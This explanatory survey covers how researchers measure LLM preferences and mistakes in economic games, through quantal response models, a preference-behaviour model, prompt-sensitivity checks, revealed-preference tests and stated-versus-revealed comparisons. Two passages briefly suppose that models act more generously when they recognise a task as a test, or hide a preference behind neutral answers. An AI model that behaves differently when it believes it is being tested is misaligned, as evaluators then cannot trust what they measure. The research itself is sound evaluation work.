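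### Three explanations for a 30 per cent cooperation rate

Suppose a model cooperates in 30 per cent of one-shot dilemmas with the standard payoffs, and believes that the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating earns the model 1.5 points on average, and defecting earns it 3. The other player averages 4 points if the model cooperates and 0.5 if it defects. Defecting therefore gains the model 1.5 points and costs the other player 3.5. If the model adds w times the other player's payoff to its own, its advantage from defecting is

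d = 1.5 − 3.5w,

and its cooperation rate is 1/(1 + e^(βd)). This rate is 30 per cent whenever βd is 0.847.

A selfish agent (w = 0) with precision β = 0.565 meets that condition. So does a more precise agent (β = 2) that puts a weight of about 0.31 on the other player's payoff. Infinitely many other pairs of β and w also fit. An agent that intends to defect but picks at random 60 per cent of the time would cooperate at the same rate, because half of its random picks are cooperative.

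The table shows what these three agents would do if the payoffs changed. In the last row, the temptation, which is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, rises from 5 to 8 for both players.

| Payoffs | Selfish, β = 0.565 | Weight 0.31 on the other, β = 2 | Selfish, random 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| All doubled | 15.5% | 15.5% | 30% |
| Temptation of 8 | 15.5% | 5% | 30% |

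Doubling every payoff doubles d for both logit agents. They started with the same βd, so they still cooperate at the same rate as each other, and the same is true for any other common multiple. The scaling test can therefore distinguish logit noise from random lapses, but it can't show whether the agent cares about the other player.

The higher temptation does show this because it raises the model's own gain from defecting and the other player's loss by different proportions. The gain doubles from 1.5 to 3, while the loss rises from 3.5 to 5, so d becomes 3 − 5w. This doubles d for the selfish agent and more than triples it, from 0.42 to 1.46, for the agent that cares about the other player.

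An experimenter needs enough trials to see the difference. With a temptation of 8, one agent would cooperate about 31 times in 200 trials and the other about 10 times, a gap that is easy to detect. In 30 trials, one would cooperate about five times and the other once or twice, and chance could easily hide the gap.

The example assumes that the experimenter knows the model's belief. If the belief is unknown, let q be the probability the model assigns to the other player cooperating. A selfish agent then gains 1 + q points by defecting under the standard payoffs, and 1 + 4q when the temptation is 8. For any q, a selfish logit agent that cooperates 30 per cent of the time in the standard game will cooperate at least 11 per cent of the time in the altered one, unless it expects more cooperation after the temptation rises, which would be odd. A rate of 5 per cent in the altered game would therefore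 count against selfishness even without a measured belief, although the test would be stronger if the experimenter also asked the model for its belief in a copy of the conversation.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player follows the logit rule and correctly anticipates how often the others choose each action. If two selfish players in the standard dilemma each cooperate with probability p, then

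p = 1/(1 + e^(β(1 + p))).

The same 30 per cent cooperation rate now implies a precision of about 0.65, compared with 0.565 when we assumed a 50 per cent belief. Only the assumption about beliefs has changed. As the precision, β, increases, players make fewer mistakes and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Quantal response also rules out some explanations. Defection is dominant in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a selfish logit agent never cooperates more than half of the time, whatever its precision or beliefs. In Brookins and DeBacker's study, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65.4 per cent of the time, so something else must have contributed, such as concern for the other player, a habit of picking one label, or the instruction to pretend to be human.

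### Estimating the depth of reasoning

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025), Jia, Yuan and colleagues used a version of this approach to estimate how many steps ahead a model reasons about its opponent. Their method, truncated quantal response equilibrium, drops the requirement that players' beliefs be correct. The study covers 22 models and 13 games.

The method assumes that players reason at different levels. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player expects opponents to be at level 0, a level-2 player expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. A level-k player chooses by the logit rule with a precision of γk, so deeper reasoners are also more exact. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

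f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ)/k!,

where τ is the average level. The predicted rate for each action is the average of the logit probabilities over all levels, weighted by these shares. For each model and game, the researchers collected 30 answers and found the values of τ and γ that made those answers most probable. They treat τ as the measure of strategic depth and γ as a measure of consistency. The table gives τ for five of the models.

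| Model | Competitive game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Bayesian game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| o3-mini | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE (3B) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Counting ties, o3-mini had the highest score in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. Jia and colleagues conclude that these three reasoning models lead overall, that model size alone doesn't determine depth of reasoning, and that longer reasoning doesn't consistently improve decisions. Asking other models to reason step by step also had mixed effects. In the study's earlier version, it raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 1.1 to 4.3 in the competitive game but lowered it from 3.4 to 0.3 in the stag hunt.

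These estimates assume that a player's utility is its own payoff, which makes the dilemma score hard to interpret. The method predicts at most 50 per cent cooperation in the dilemma, so a model that always cooperated out of concern for the other player would fit no better than one that chose at random. At very high precision, only level-0 players cooperate, and they do so half of the time, so the overall cooperation rate is e^(−τ)/2. The exact estimate of τ for o1, 0.143, is what this formula gives for 13 cooperative choices out of 30. Those choices may reflect poor reasoning, or good reasoning by a model that gives weight to the other player's points. The second explanation would mean that o1 failed to follow the prompt, which told models to maximise their own number.

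The competitive games offer some evidence on whether a low score in the dilemma reflects weak strategic reasoning or concern for the other player. In a strictly zero-sum game, the other player's payoff is the negative of your own, so if you give their payoff weight w, your payoff u becomes (1 − w)u. As long as w is below 1, this doesn't change which action you prefer, so concern for the other player can't distort a test of reasoning in such a game. The study's competitive games are only roughly zero-sum (one outcome in the basic version pays 0 and 5), but o1's high score there suggests that a general inability to reason strategically doesn't explain its low score in the dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 scored high in the dilemma and low in the competitive games. Its low score may reflect deliberate randomizing, because the game has no equilibrium in which each player always picks the same action, and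 the method treats random play as level 0.

The researchers also estimate two parameters, average depth and γ, from the dilemma's single cooperation rate. A rate of 30 per cent implies an average depth of about 0.5 if γ is very large, but about 1.4 if γ is 0.5. Games with three actions provide more information, but in a two-action game where both players face the same payoffs, the method can't separate shallow reasoning from noise, which is what γ was included to do.

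Some of the games don't require much depth of reasoning either. In the two Bayesian games, the player doesn't know which of two payoff tables applies, but the first row is better in both tables whatever the opponent does. A model can therefore choose it without considering probabilities, and a model that always picked the first option would get a perfect score. In one of these games, five models have the same estimate of τ, 4.225. This is probably a ceiling in the fitting procedure, because when a model picks the best row 30 times out of 30, the fit keeps improving as τ rises.

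In the basic stag hunt, each player gets 8 if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts alone gets 0, while the safe action pays 7 or 5, depending on the other player's choice. Against a random opponent, hunting earns 4 on average and the safe action earns 6, so under this method the safe action counts as deeper reasoning. Jia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 excels in cooperative games because its training optimised it for mutual benefit. In this game, however, a high τ with high precision would mean that DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the safe action over the cooperative one.

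Jia and colleagues tested whether demographic persona traits such as sex, religion or marital status changed each model's estimated depth. In the regressions published with the earlier version of the paper, about 30 of 484 coefficients are significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about 24. The study's claims about personas therefore need caution, and the reported increase in GPT-4o's depth with a female persona, which is one of those 30 results, needs replication.

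*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different action. In the 11–20 money request game, each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. If a player with no strategy asks for 20, one step of reasoning leads to 19 and two steps lead to 18. The experimenter can therefore infer the depth from the request without estimating γ. However, a request for 17 may reflect memorized published results instead of three steps of reasoning.

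### The Preference-Behavior Model

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) is the most complete attempt to estimate motives and mistakes together. Its Preference-Behavior Model uses a utility function to describe what an agent values and five further parameters to describe how the agent departs from maximising that utility.

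The utility of an outcome is

U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − s|X − Y| + vE]/10,

where X is the agent's own earnings, Y is the partner's earnings and E is an environmental outcome. The weight m is for money, s is for the gap between the two players' earnings and v is for the environment. A negative s means that the agent likes inequality. The altruism parameter a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. In the notation used for the dilemma, w equals a/(1 − a), so a weight of 0.31 on the other player corresponds to an altruism of about 0.24.

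The three weights m, |s| and v must add up to 1. Without this rule, doubling all the weights and halving the precision would leave every predicted choice unchanged, just as doubling the payoffs couldn't separate the two agents in the worked example. The estimates therefore show only relative priorities.

| Parameter | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Precision, β | Choices that follow utility more or less closely |
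| Discounting, δ | Less weight on later rounds |
| One-step planning, ω | Decisions that ignore later rounds altogether |
| Repetition, b | A tendency to repeat or avoid the last action |
| Lapses, ε | Choices made at random |

With 11 possible actions, the probability of choosing a particular one is

P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P(full) + ωP(one)] + ε/11.

P(full) is the logit probability for an agent that considers all the remaining rounds and discounts later ones, and P(one) is the probability for an agent that considers only the current round. Both give the previous action a bonus of b, so a b of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of repeating it.

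Abels and colleagues estimate all the parameters together by Bayesian inference, which produces a range of plausible combinations instead of a single best fit. They chose starting assumptions that favour careful planning and few errors. If an odd preference and a mistake explain the data about equally well, the estimates will therefore lean towards the odd preference.

### Designing games that separate the motives

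In each of three dilemmas, a language model plays with a scripted partner for one to five rounds. Each player receives 10 tokens per round and chooses a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
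- In the common-pool resource game, they choose how much effort to spend on extracting a shared resource, which can collapse.

The prompt includes the partner's rule, such as copying the agent's last move. If the agent understands the rule, there is little uncertainty about what it believes its partner will do. The rule also lets the researchers calculate the consequences of each action. The environmental outcome is measured in its own units and never adds to either player's earnings.

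Researchers can separate motives by varying the scenarios. In some public goods games, contributions help the partner but harm the environment, so an agent that cares about the partner should contribute and one that cares about the environment should not. In the collective-risk game, a selfish agent should cover a shortfall only if the contribution is smaller than the expected loss. If missing the threshold brings a 50 per cent chance of losing all 10 tokens kept in that round, a selfish agent should contribute up to 5 tokens to meet it. If there is only a 10 per cent chance of losing a quarter of them, the expected loss is 0.25 tokens, and any contribution suggests another motive or a mistake.

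Abels and colleagues tested three recent open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played with no persona and with 24 personas that combined priorities over its own earnings, the partner's earnings, equality and the environment. Each combination of model, persona and game had 500 scenarios. The researchers ran 100 of these ten times, which helps to measure noise, and the other 400 once, which covers more trade-offs. This makes 1,400 plays per combination, compared with 30 answers behind each estimate in the truncated quantal response study.

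### Generous in surveys, selfish in games

The same models also completed 15 preference-elicitation instruments, each a set of simple choices designed to measure one kind of preference. In some, the model divides money with a passive recipient. In others, it chooses between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental cause, or using them to retire European emission permits. Researchers developed ten of these instruments for people, and Abels and colleagues designed the other five. They fitted the same utility function to the answers. They included only precision and lapses as sources of error, because these one-shot decisions involve no planning.

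For models with no persona, the elicitation tasks and the games gave sharply different results. In the elicitation tasks, all three models valued the partner's earnings about as much as their own (an altruism of about 0.5), but in all three games their estimated altruism was close to zero. The environmental weight was also high in the elicitation tasks and much lower in the games. The inequality weight was close to zero in both.

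In a prisoner's dilemma, an altruism of 0.5 (equivalent to w = 1) makes cooperation the better choice against either move, while an altruism of zero makes defection better. Someone who relied on the elicitation tasks would therefore predict the wrong choice for an agent with the preferences estimated from the games.

Different weights can sometimes lead to the same action, so Abels and colleagues also compared predicted and actual outcomes. They used the last round, where there are no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a gap between the two. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than the elicitation results predicted. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they earned a lot and left their partners with little.

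Selfish play didn't always hurt the partner. In the collective-risk game, an agent that pays to avoid a loss protects both players. In the resource game, an agent that extracts too much lowers its own return. Partners can therefore earn a lot in these games even when the agent has almost no altruism, and an experimenter who counted "cooperative" actions would have missed this.

The results don't show why the models were less generous in games. A model might give less weight to the payoff of a partner that follows a fixed rule than to that of a recipient in a giving task. It might also recognise the giving tasks as tests of generosity. The amount of reasoning could matter too, since the published methods specify low reasoning effort for the elicitation tasks but don't give a setting for the games. It would be informative to repeat the comparison with the same payoffs, description of the other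 player and reasoning setting in both formats.

### Recovering the personas

The personas test fidelity because each one tells the model what to value. Twenty-three have numerical targets, which Abels and colleagues compared with the weights they estimated from the choices. The remaining persona has no target because it cares about none of the outcomes.

| Source of the estimates | Correlation with persona targets |
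|---|---|
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 |
| Public goods game | 0.89 |
| Common-pool resource game | 0.87 |
| Elicitation tasks | 0.83 |

The models clearly responded to their personas' broad priorities. In the games, average estimated altruism was 0.05 for personas that cared directly only about their own earnings and 0.93 for those that cared directly only about their partner's. Estimates for personas that cared only about increasing or reducing inequality were also very close to their targets.

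The correlations can be high even if the models don't reproduce the target weights exactly, because many of the targets are at the ends of the scale and separating those is enough to produce a high correlation. In the games, personas with a target money weight of 1/3 had an average estimate of 0.47, and those with a target of 1/2 averaged 0.48. The persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the resource game.

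These departures aren't necessarily failures to follow instructions, because the prompts contain no numerical weights. One persona cares "strongly" about its own earnings and the environment, and another cares "deeply" about those two goals and equality. The researchers interpret these descriptions as equal weights, 1/2 per goal for the first persona and 1/3 for the second, but a user who wrote them might accept a range of compromises. The environmental persona is a clearer failure, since its prompt says that nobody's earnings matter for their own sake. Even there, the model may have misunderstood how extraction affects the resource, and this misunderstanding may appear in the fitted weights as a change in priorities.

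### Prediction and transfer between games

A model with nine fitted parameters can match past choices without predicting new ones well, so Abels and colleagues tested its predictions on scenarios left out of the fit. They compared the full model with four simpler ones.

| Simpler model | Preferences | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Persona targets | Near-perfect planning and choice |
| B | Persona targets | All five behavioural parameters fitted |
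| C | Persona targets | Perfect planning, precision fitted |
| D | Fitted | Near-perfect planning and choice |

The full model generally predicted better than all four. Its advantage over B is the most informative because both can represent the same mistakes. This advantage suggests that the language models' choices differ systematically from the persona targets in ways the behavioural parameters can't explain. The advantage over D shows that allowing for error improves prediction, but not that all five kinds of error are necessary. Removing one parameter at a time while keeping the fitted preferences would show whether planning limits or repetition, for example, add anything to simple logit noise.

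The researchers then used the parameters fitted to one game to predict choices in another, without refitting them. They compared these predictions with those of model A, which is given the persona's targets and assumes near-perfect play. The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as model A did. The exceptions were slightly less accurate predictions for Qwen in the resource game, and for Muse in the public goods game when the parameters came from the resource game. Parameters from the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for both of the other games.

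Transferred parameters also always gave the observed choices a higher probability than model A did. This result is less impressive because model A gives almost no probability to any action except its top-ranked one, so a single deviation sharply lowers the probability of the observed choices. Transfers from the collective-risk game predicted overall outcomes better than model A in every case, but transfers from the resource game to the public goods game always predicted them worse. A fairer benchmark than model A would combine the persona's targets with the amount of noise estimated in the other game.

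Across personas, preference estimates from one game correlated with those from another about as strongly as the persona targets did, and sometimes more strongly. They also predicted the other game's estimates better than the elicitation estimates did, especially for the money and environment weights. Some departures from the instructions therefore seem to recur across games.

Most of this is evidence about assigned priorities, not the models' own dispositions. The correlations compare 23 deliberately different personas, so they would be high if each model followed its prompt in every game. The condition without a persona provides only one profile per model and game. In those profiles, altruism stayed near zero in all three games, but every model's environmental weight was higher in the collective-risk game than in the resource game. The transfer test also carries over the preferences and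 the behavioural parameters together, so it can't show how much each contributes to its success.

### What a good fit leaves open

A utility function can predict a model's choices well even if the model computes nothing like it. Abels and colleagues say their logit rule doesn't imply that a language model calculates each action's value and then picks with some randomness. A model that had learned to contribute more when the prompt mentions the environment could produce similar data. A good fit also doesn't settle whether the model has preferences in any deeper sense.

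With this function, the researchers also can't distinguish some motives from indifference. Altruism can't fall below zero, so an agent that wanted its partner to earn as little as possible would score at or near zero, like an agent that didn't care what its partner earned. The near-zero altruism in the games could therefore reflect mild spite. The inequality term treats earning more than the partner and earning less alike, so if an agent enjoys the first and dislikes the second, the two attitudes could partly cancel out and produce an inequality weight close to zero.

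The function also omits reciprocity, since it depends on what each player receives and not on how the partner behaved. If an agent punished a partner for contributing nothing, the fitted model could account for the punishment only through the other weights, the planning parameters or noise. This could plausibly happen, because several of the scripted partners respond to the agent's earlier choices.

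Relying on disclosed partner rules also limits how far the results apply, because agents in actual use rarely know their counterpart's strategy. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that, with unknown partners, mistaken expectations could look like preferences, and that even in the games they studied, their joint estimates don't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. They also used only one wording for each game and each persona.

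Researchers can check part of this before they collect data by simulating agents with known preferences in the planned scenarios and seeing whether the fit recovers those preferences. The personas can't replace this simulation, because nobody knows how closely a model adopts the priorities in its prompt. The simulated agents should include some that the utility function can't describe, such as a spiteful agent and one that follows a fixed habit. If the fit assigns these agents plausible weights and predicts their choices almost as well as the other agents' choices, a good fit to a language model's choices is weak evidence that the model has the preferences in the function.

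## Testing whether the behaviour is stable enough to measure

A fitted utility function that passes these checks still describes only choices made under particular prompts. If rewording the instructions would change those choices, the estimate reflects the wording as much as the agent. An experimenter can test this by keeping the payoffs fixed, changing something that shouldn't matter, and seeing whether the choices stay the same.

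### Tests with the payoffs held fixed

| What the experimenter changes | What a shift in choices may mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt runs again) | Sampling noise |
| Wording | Sensitivity to phrasing, or a paraphrase with a different meaning |
| Names and order of the options | A habit of picking one label or position |
| Cover story | Sensitivity to context, or a motive that the story introduces |
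| Language | Sensitivity to language, or a translation error |
| Model version | An update that altered the model's behaviour |

Repeating the same prompt shows how much a model's choices vary when nothing has changed, which provides a baseline for the other tests. At temperature zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so it can look stable on this test and still choose differently when the wording changes.

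Wording can have a very large effect on what models choose. Wang and Zhang gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of their voting game, 20 times each. The models chose option B in 4.3 per cent of replies to the first version, which emphasised individual risk, and in 68.8 per cent of replies to the second, which emphasised cooperation. Logically equivalent prompts can therefore draw attention to different consequences. This is only one pair of prompts, so we can't tell from it how much a typical rewording matters.

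The position of an option can affect a model's choice as much as its content. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. When the portfolios were identical, nine models almost always favoured one position.

To remove this bias, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of portfolios twice, once in each order. Suppose a model picks a portfolio 82 per cent of the time when it comes first and 62 per cent when it comes second. The log-odds of picking it are the natural logarithm of the chance of picking it divided by the chance of not picking it. Here they are about 1.5 and 0.5. Their average, 1, measures the model's preference for the portfolio, and half their difference, 0.5, measures the advantage of coming first. Log-odds of 1 mean that the model would pick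 the portfolio 73 per cent of the time without that advantage.

Researchers disagree about what an order effect means. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks each question with the options in both orders and counts a switch from one option to the other as a failure to have a definite preference. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that a model may always pick "A" to express indifference when the prompt demands an answer. An experimenter can test that explanation by making one option slightly better. An indifferent agent should then choose the better option wherever it appears, while an agent with a strong position habit may not. Buchanan and Foster found that all 12 models they tested preferred portfolios with a higher return and lower risk, but they removed the position effect before scoring, so the result doesn't show how often position overrode a better option.

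Adding a third portfolio that was strictly worse than an existing one changed the odds between the original two in every model, although it shouldn't affect that choice. The models' ranking of portfolios was steadier than the strength of their preferences. Most game studies report how often an agent picks an action, which depends on the strength of its preferences as well as their ranking. An experimenter can run the same test in a game by adding an action that always gives a lower payoff than one of the others.

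A new cover story can give an agent a good reason to choose differently. If a prisoner's dilemma is retold as a story about dumping waste in a river, an agent that favours protecting rivers has a reason to cooperate that isn't in the payoff table. It is therefore better to compare stories with similar moral content, such as two shops setting prices and two hotels setting room rates.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the effect of language by asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to compare the same outcomes in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The resulting rankings correlated strongly, but a correlation can be high even when the overall level changes. If a model cooperates in 20, 40 and 60 per cent of runs of three games in English, and in 40, 60 and 80 per cent in Spanish, the correlation is perfect although the model cooperates more in every game in Spanish. Translation errors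 can also look like a language effect, as could have happened with the Arabic and Chinese prompts that told players to maximise a penalty, so each language needs its own comprehension test.

Model updates are the easiest change to miss, because a provider can replace the model behind a name. Buchanan and Foster used a dated identifier for GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-08-06) but one ending in "latest" for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which may later refer to a different model. Researchers should use dated identifiers where they exist, save their exact prompts, and rerun some of them before comparing new results with old ones. Behaviour can differ a lot between versions, as cooperation did between generations of small models from OpenAI and Google.

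### Separating wording from noise

Suppose two models play the same dilemma under two wordings, and we know their true cooperation rates.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 30% | 70% | 50% |

If we count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the variance of a single choice is p(1 − p), where p is the cooperation rate. For Model A, this is 0.25 under either wording, and changing the wording adds no variance. For Model B, it is 0.21 under either wording, but the cooperation rates under the two wordings each differ from their average by 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04. Both models therefore have a total variance of 0.25, and a study that pooled each model's choices across wordings would find no difference between them.

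We can also split the variance across all four cells of the table.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Difference between the models' averages | 0 |
| Effect of wording shared by both models | 0.01 |
| Effect of wording that differs between the models | 0.01 |
| Sampling noise | 0.23 |

The average rates for the two wordings are 40 and 60 per cent, each 10 points from the overall average, and this difference is the shared effect. Each cell differs by another 10 points from the rate that these averages predict, and this is the effect that differs between the models. This second effect determines whether a comparison of models can be trusted. A study that used only wording 1 would report that Model A was more cooperative by 20 points, while one that used only wording 2 would report that Model B was more cooperative by 20 points.

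In practice, measured rates differ between wordings partly by chance. With ten runs per wording, Model A's measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 16 points, even though wording has no effect on its behaviour. The experimenter can correct for this by subtracting the expected noise from the variance of the measured rates. The expected noise is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the model's rate and n is the number of runs per wording. In larger studies, a logistic regression with random effects for model, wording and their combination can make the same correction.

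When wording affects behaviour, testing more wordings improves an estimate much more than repeating the same one. Suppose there are many possible wordings, and half make Model B cooperate 30 per cent of the time and half 70 per cent. If the experimenter draws W of them at random and spreads 1,000 runs evenly across them, the standard error of Model B's average cooperation rate is √(0.04/W + 0.21/1000).

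| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 points |

A confidence interval calculated from 1,000 runs of one prompt would extend about three percentage points either way. It would be correct for that prompt but badly wrong for the model's behaviour in general.

### Testing choices for consistency

Economists can test whether a set of choices could come from one stable goal by having the agent repeatedly spend a budget on two goods at different prices. In a version of the dictator game, the goods are points for the agent and points for another player. Suppose the agent makes the two choices below, where its own points are listed first.

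| Prices | Chosen bundle | Cost | Rejected bundle | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 2 + 8 = 10 | (4, 2) | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 8 + 2 = 10 | (2, 4) | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The agent gave away more when giving was more expensive. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left over. At the first prices, it chose (2, 4) when it could have spent those 2 on itself and bought (6, 2). If more points for either player are always better, (2, 4) must be at least as good as (6, 2) and therefore better than (4, 2). At the second prices, it chose (4, 2) when it could have bought (2, 6), so by the same reasoning (4, 2) must be better than (2, 4). These conclusions contradict each other, so no single utility function that rises with both players' points fits the two choices.

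The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this argument to any number of choices. Bundle A is revealed preferred to bundle B if the agent chose A when B was affordable, or if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. The choices violate GARP if the agent also chose B when A was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits all of them (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

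The usual score for near misses is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how far all the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradictions. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80 per cent of the chosen one, so the score is 0.8. Choices that satisfy GARP score 1.

GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on this test. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the model 25 budgets in each of four areas: risky assets, payments now or later, giving to another person, and food. Over 100 repetitions, its average score was at least 0.997 in every area, while the human averages were between 0.963 and 0.985. The test was hard to pass by choosing at random, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

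The scores fell when the researchers changed how the prompt stated the prices. The original wording gave the number of units one point would buy, and the new wording gave the number of points one unit would cost. The budgets were the same, but the average score dropped to 0.70 for giving and to about 0.9 in the other areas, a larger fall than in people's scores.

The fitted preferences suggest that GPT-3.5 may have achieved its high scores by copying the ratio of the printed numbers. In all four areas, both parameters of its utility function (the weight on one good and the curvature) were between 0.46 and 0.52. An agent with both at 0.5 divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys two units of one good or one unit of the other, the agent spends two thirds of its points on the first good. A model could do this by copying the ratio, without considering risk, patience,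 generosity or food, and it would pass GARP. Copying would also explain why the amounts that GPT-3.5 bought in the risk and time tasks barely responded to price under the new wording, although it doesn't explain the lower consistency scores. The estimates are averages, so they can't confirm that the model copied the ratio.

Passing GARP shows that one goal could explain the agent's choices. It doesn't show whether that goal is good, or even which goal the agent has, since many utility functions fit any finite set of choices that passes. The result also applies only to the prompt that produced it. If the two choices in the example came from different wordings of the prompt, each wording would pass on its own. Experimenters should test each wording separately and then test the pooled choices. If only the pooled choices fail, the agent chooses consistently under each wording, but no single goal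 explains its choices across all of them.

People often fail GARP. In the data that *GARP-EFM* (2026) uses, only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied it over 50 choices. CCEI scores from different studies are hard to compare, because they depend on which budgets the experimenter offers. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) gives an example in which the score rises as preferences become less stable.

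### Stated and revealed preferences

Another kind of consistency test compares a model's stated preferences with the preferences its choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases of each, and matched them with specific scenarios. The share of answers favouring a given principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

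Some of that difference isn't inconsistency. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose partners, but the matching scenarios cast the model as a person choosing between two partners. A model could believe that most people value looks and still choose the richer partner. Another general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of the matching scenarios, two people die to save five. Changing one's answer when the number of deaths doubles needn't contradict the general principle.

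The size of the gap also depends on which answers the prompt allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (January 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. They obtained stated rankings by asking about pairs of values in the abstract, and revealed rankings from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They varied whether the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and left those neutral answers out of the rankings.

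| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher for many models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions. If a model has no preference between privacy and creativity, for example, forcing a choice produces an arbitrary answer that distorts the ranking. Allowing neutral answers limits the ranking to comparisons where the model has a clear preference.

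Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, because many models then gave them most of the time. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model answers neutrally on about 90 per cent of them, its ranking of the values depends on only a dozen. A low correlation in this condition is weak evidence that the model contradicts itself, because there are so few choices to compare.

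The gap between stated and revealed preferences therefore comes partly from the questionnaire, so a study that reports a gap needs to report which answers the questionnaire allowed. The middle row of the table is the most relevant to games, since a player usually has to make a move. The abstract questions should allow a neutral answer. To record "it depends" in the game itself, a study can use the strategy method, which shows what the choice depends on.

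### Whether models have preferences

Mazeika and colleagues make the strongest claim, that models have coherent values and that these become more coherent as models grow. They required 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, averaged each model's choices, and then fitted a utility to every outcome.

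The largest models had cyclic preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar when the researchers changed the phrasing or the labels, or asked the question after a long programming task.

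These results are good evidence that large models don't choose at random. However, an agent that always picked the more pleasant-sounding outcome would never produce a cycle either. Rankings of very different outcomes can also stay similar across prompts even if choices between close alternatives are unstable, and choices in games are often close.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that apparent preferences are often products of the test format. They re-examined Mazeika and colleagues' result that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some of 11 countries over others. When the researchers added a midpoint meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

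They found similar effects in other tasks. Reversing the order of the answers in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often changed models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries. Asking for reasons before a rating also changed which style of cover letter the models favoured. Results can also conflict between studies. Every model in Buchanan and Foster's study avoided risk when it had to answer with a single letter, whereas *Sparks of Rationality* reports that reasoning models tend to maximise expected money when the prompt gives no goal. The answer format may explain part of this difference, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

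However, GPT-4o's neutral answers don't prove that it values all lives equally. Its training may have taught it to avoid looking biased, in which case the neutral answer hides a preference that the forced choice reveals. Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. Unequal numbers would provide a better test, because a model that values lives equally should choose to save 11 people over 10 whatever their nationalities, even if "no preference" is available. Khan and colleagues also used a different method from the original study to quantify preferences, and they accept that stable preferences may exist in narrow cases.

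A third position is that a measured disposition can usefully summarise behaviour in a stated context, whether or not the model has anything like an inner payoff. On this view, the summary should be judged by how well it predicts new choices and how far those predictions extend. Buchanan and Foster's results partly support this position. With one prompt template, a utility function with a single risk parameter accounted for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the open-weight models' preferences between portfolios.

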